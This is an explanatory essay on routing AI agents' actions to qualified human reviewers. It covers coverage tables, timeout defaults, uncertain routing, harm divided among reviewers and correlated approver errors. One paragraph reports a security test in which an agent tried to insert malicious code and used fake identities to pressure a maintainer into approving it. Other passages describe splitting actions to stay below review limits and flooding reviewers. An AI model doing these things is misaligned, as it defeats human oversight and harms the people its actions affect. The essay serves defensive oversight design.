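The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the U.N. Five Separate Times Over Calls for Murder* (2018) quotes a report by United Nations investigators about a post that called a human rights worker a "national traitor". Commenters urged people to kill him. The investigators reported the post to Facebook four times, and each time Facebook replied that it broke no specific rule. Facebook removed it several weeks later, after the investigators got help from a contact at the company. It is unclear from the article who reviewed the post or whether they could read it, so the shortage may not explain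 this mistake.

In another case Reuters describes, activists complained for six weeks about a post that called an aid worker a traitor. A Facebook employee then explained that the company had rejected the complaint because the activists had reported the photograph and not the comment above it. Even a reviewer who knew the language could have rejected the complaint, because it identified the wrong part of the post.

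Facebook had more than 60 Burmese-language reviewers by June 2018, and Facebook (2018) reported in November that it had hired 99. Myanmar had about 18 million active users, so there was one reviewer for every 180,000, compared with one for every 1.8 million in 2015. Activists had been warning the company since 2013. Finding and training qualified reviewers can take years, so a company should check whether it has them before it lets agents act in a new field.

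### A table of who can review what

A coverage table lists each kind of action beside the people qualified to review it. The invented company's table might look like this, with one more kind of action added:

| Kind of action | Qualified reviewer | Qualified deputy | If neither is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database changes | Database engineer | None | Hold risky changes; the check decides the rest |
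| Access grants | Security engineer | None | Hold risky grants; the check decides the rest |
| Payments | Finance officer | None | Hold |
| Changes to a 20-year-old payroll program | None | None | Refuse |

Neither the security engineer nor the deputy in training counts as a qualified deputy for database changes, because neither catches enough of the dangerous ones. The table should be based on measured catch rates where possible, since a table copied from a code ownership file may name people who no longer know the code.

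*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises naming, before deployment, the person or role that owns each consequential decision, because if an escalation has no owner, no one is accountable for the resulting decision. It also warns that listing someone in an escalation table doesn't keep their skills up to date.

A table that lists only one reviewer in each row leaves some actions without an available reviewer for most of the week. Someone who works 40 hours is absent for the other 128, or 76% of the time, while agents can run all night. A deputy who works the same hours helps only with holidays and illness. If each of them misses 12% of working days and their absences are unrelated, both are away on about 1.4% of working days, and more often if they take holidays at the same time. Actions that come up at night need a reviewer on a different shift or on call, unless the agent can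 wait until morning.

The company can check the table against its approval log. If people not listed in the table approved 30 of last month's 200 high-risk actions, the gate isn't enforcing the table.

### When nobody answers

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) gives an approval request three possible outcomes. Approval lets the action run, rejection ends it, and a timeout either ends it or keeps it on hold.

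For an access grant with a 5% chance of danger, the invented company's expected losses show how much the default matters:

| What the gate does after a timeout | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Approves the grant | 5.00 |
| Blocks it | 1.90 |
| Lets the automated check decide | 1.60 |
| Holds it until the security engineer reviews it | 1.35 plus the cost of the delay |

Approval is by far the worst default. The check is slightly better than blocking here, but worse once the chance of danger exceeds about 6%. Most actions that a well-designed gate holds for a person should be riskier than that. Holding the grant is better than leaving it to the check if the loss from delay is less than 0.25. That loss may be far greater for an urgent repair during an outage, so urgent actions need a qualified person on call.

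*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter safeguard than a time limit, in which the agent stays suspended until a named authority responds. This prevents silence from counting as approval, but someone still has to notice that the agent has stopped.

A held action can also become outdated before anyone reviews it. The contractor who needed access on Monday may have left by Wednesday, when the security engineer returns and approves the grant. In *Faramesh* (2026), the system records a person's approval, then checks the action against its rules again before running it. The second check can catch the problem only if the rules require a current contract. The approval screen should therefore also show the reviewer what has changed since the agent made the request.

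A deadline can close a request without anyone noticing. Human Rights Myanmar, a campaign group, monitored hate speech on Facebook between August 2025 and July 2026. It reported 100 posts that had stayed up for at least a month. Facebook removed three, rejected the reports on 89 and never decided on the other eight. It rejected most of the group's reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after they were submitted, while accepted reports took varying amounts of time. The group suggests that a deadline may have closed some reports without a review, but it couldn't establish this, and batch processing could produce the same pattern. A rejected report leaves a harmful post online, much as automatically approving an agent's action after a timeout lets a harmful action run.

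A company can check its own log for the same pattern. Many approvals at exactly the time limit would suggest that nobody reviewed those actions.

### When the router is unsure

A command that grants access through a database could reasonably go to either engineer. Suppose the router gives it a 60% chance of being best treated as a database change and a 40% chance of being an access grant. If the two engineers make mistakes independently, the options compare as follows:

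| Who decides | Average catch rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Database engineer | 64% | 2.40 |
| Security engineer | 61% | 2.55 |
| Automated check | 64% | 1.90 |
| Both engineers, either of whom can block it | 90% | 1.70 |

When an action is clearly a database change, asking both engineers is slightly worse than asking only the database engineer. But asking both is the best option when the chance that the action is really an access grant is between about 7% and 85%.

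These figures are useful only if the router's confidence is accurate. A router that is confident but wrong will send the command to one person, who may be the wrong one. That person needs an easy way to pass it on, and each transfer gives the company an example it can use to correct the router. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends comparing people's decisions with the automated monitor's at each risk level, which would reveal any level where the two often disagree.

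### Harm divided among reviewers

An agent asks the security engineer to let a contractor read a shared folder. An hour later, it asks the database engineer to export the customer table to that folder. Each request is reasonable on its own, but together the two approvals give the contractor access to every customer's details.

Neither engineer has made a mistake that would show up in a catch rate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that results from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. Splitting an action into smaller ones can also keep it below the risk tier that requires review. If the company holds payments above 1,000 for review, ten payments of 900 to the same supplier go through without review, so the limit should apply to the running total paid to each supplier.

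Sending all the steps of a task to one reviewer would let that reviewer see how they combine, but the reviewer may be unqualified to judge half of them. A better rule is to alert both reviewers when a new action involves something one of them recently opened or changed, and to show them the combined effect. The router can do this only if it has a record of the whole task. The Gradient Institute recommends logging every action and handover between agents, mapping how information moves between them, and checking the final result against the user's original request.

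The institute also suggests testing whether people can follow such a record. Reviewers would reconstruct a finished task and explain where someone could have intervened. The company would measure their accuracy, the time they take and the handovers they miss. This test is more relevant than a catch rate on single actions when a task's steps went to several people.

### Requesters who choose a lenient approver

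When the person who wants an action approved can choose the reviewer, they have a reason to choose someone who rarely objects. The clearest evidence that this does harm comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of audits under this system falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit.

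The researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For half of them, they changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants' pollution fell too. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

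Gujarat already barred auditors from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. These rules didn't prevent inaccurate reporting, so a company that relied only on rotating approvers might also be disappointed. But Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so they can't say how much random assignment contributed. Unlike the auditors, reviewers at a company don't earn fees from the people whose requests they approve, though they may want favours or an easy working relationship.

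The requester may also be the agent itself. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) summarises an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed after a security test in July 2026. An agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. A human reviewer caught the attempt. The institute had switched off some of the safety filters, and the models and settings it tested aren't commercially available. Even so, an agent should have no say in who reviews its actions and no way to contact the reviewer outside the approval screen.

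### Assigning reviewers partly at random

Academic conferences have a similar problem, because reviewers can bid for the papers they want. Some make deals with authors to give favourable reviews, and others seek out papers they dislike to reject them. In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) limit both by capping the chance that any reviewer is assigned any particular paper.

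The usual method gives each pairing of reviewer and paper a similarity score, based on things like the reviewer's publications and bids, and chooses the assignment with the highest total. Theirs has two steps:

1. Find the probability of each pairing that gives the highest expected total score, without letting any probability exceed its cap or any reviewer exceed their workload.
2. Draw an actual assignment at random that matches those probabilities.

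If each reviewer's chance of getting a given paper is capped at 50%, a reviewer who lies about their interests to get a paper has at most an even chance of getting it. On data reconstructed from a 2018 machine-learning conference, this cap kept 90.8% of the highest possible total score. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) reports that such methods reduce assignment quality by 5–15%. The loss in correct judgements could be larger or smaller, because the score measures how well a reviewer's interests and background fit a paper.

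Capping one reviewer's share lowers the catch rate less when other qualified people can take the rest. If the invented company capped the security engineer's share of access grants at 50% and left the rest to the automated check, the catch rate would fall from 85% to 77.5%. If a second security engineer who catches 80% took the other half instead, it would fall only to 82.5%. The draw must include only qualified reviewers, since an even split with the database engineer would lower the rate to 62.5%. A company with a single specialist should keep its assignments as they are and have an outsider recheck a random sample of that person's approvals, as the agency did in Gujarat.

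Jecmen and colleagues' method can also avoid assigning the same paper to closely associated reviewers, such as those from the same institution. Finding the best assignment is computationally hard for an arbitrary list of forbidden pairs, but manageable when the reviewers fall into separate groups. At a gate, a rule like this could ensure that an action's two approvals don't both come from the team that requested it.

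Another rule prevents two people from reviewing each other's work. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* notes that this stops a direct exchange of favours but not a ring of three, in which each person approves the next one's requests. The rule can ban longer rings too, but the quality of assignments falls further as it does. The invented company has only three employees who can review anything, so it would soon run out of permitted reviewers.

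### Two approvers who miss the same danger

Requiring a second approval seems like a simple way to catch dangers the first reviewer misses. If each reviewer misses 20% of dangers and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%.

Now suppose that a tenth of dangers are invisible to both, perhaps because the approval screen leaves out the programs that use a deleted table. Each person still misses 20% overall, so they miss one in nine of the dangers they could have seen. The pair misses

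0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9) × (1/9) = 11%

This rate is nearly three times what it would be if the approvers judged independently. A third approver who sees the same screen would reduce it only to about 10%. Showing approvers the missing information would help more than adding another approver.

Each approver may also check less carefully because someone else is checking. If this raised each person's miss rate from 20% to 40%, and a tenth of dangers remained invisible to both, the pair would miss 20%. The company would be paying for two reviews but getting no more protection than one careful person provides. Gaube and colleagues described this risk of diffused responsibility but didn't measure its size.

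Using an AI model as the second approver doesn't guarantee independence either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. An approver can only approve or reject an action, so two approvers who are both wrong always agree. A company needs to measure how often both are wrong about the same action, which it can do by giving them the same planted test cases.

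For groups of agents that vote, the Gradient Institute recommends hiding each agent's answer from the others and varying the order in which they answer. The same precautions suit human approvers. Each approver should also be responsible for answering a specific question, such as whether a backup exists or who will gain access. If the questions don't overlap, only one person checks each answer, and the 4% calculation no longer applies.

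### The Gradient Institute's controls

The institute's August 2026 framework lists six controls against what it calls oversight saturation, the point at which agents act faster than people can check them. It gives no test results for them. Other research supports some of the controls, mostly indirectly:

| Control | Evidence from other work |
|---|---|
| Limit each reviewer's load, and slow the agents or add reviewers when it is exceeded | Turan, and Zhang and colleagues, simulated reviewers who tire; neither tested a limit at a real gate |
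| Send only the riskier actions to people | Laboratory studies found that people miss fewer targets when targets are more common |
| Give reviewers tools to search and summarise agents' records | Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught more unsafe requests when they saw the user's instruction and earlier steps; the study didn't test search tools |
| Let reviewers stop agents and undo their actions | No direct test |
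| Plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them | Airports and Anthropic have measured people this way |
| Reserve some decisions for people, to maintain their skills | Mitchell and colleagues propose something similar, also without a test |

Planting errors to measure reviewers has the strongest support, but it doesn't by itself get an action to the right person. Limiting load is sensible even without a trial. The limit should apply to each agent and requester as well as to each reviewer, because someone could deliberately flood reviewers with requests to get a dangerous one approved.

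A company can test its routing the way it tests its reviewers, by planting actions for which it already knows the right answer, in this case the right reviewer. It can include some actions at night, during holidays and in areas where two fields overlap, and record where each one goes and what happens if nobody answers. This takes little reviewing time, because the company can withdraw each action as soon as it reaches someone. If all of 60 planted actions reach a qualified person in time, the true failure rate for actions like them is probably below 5%. If even one is approved automatically because nobody answered in time, the default needs fixing.
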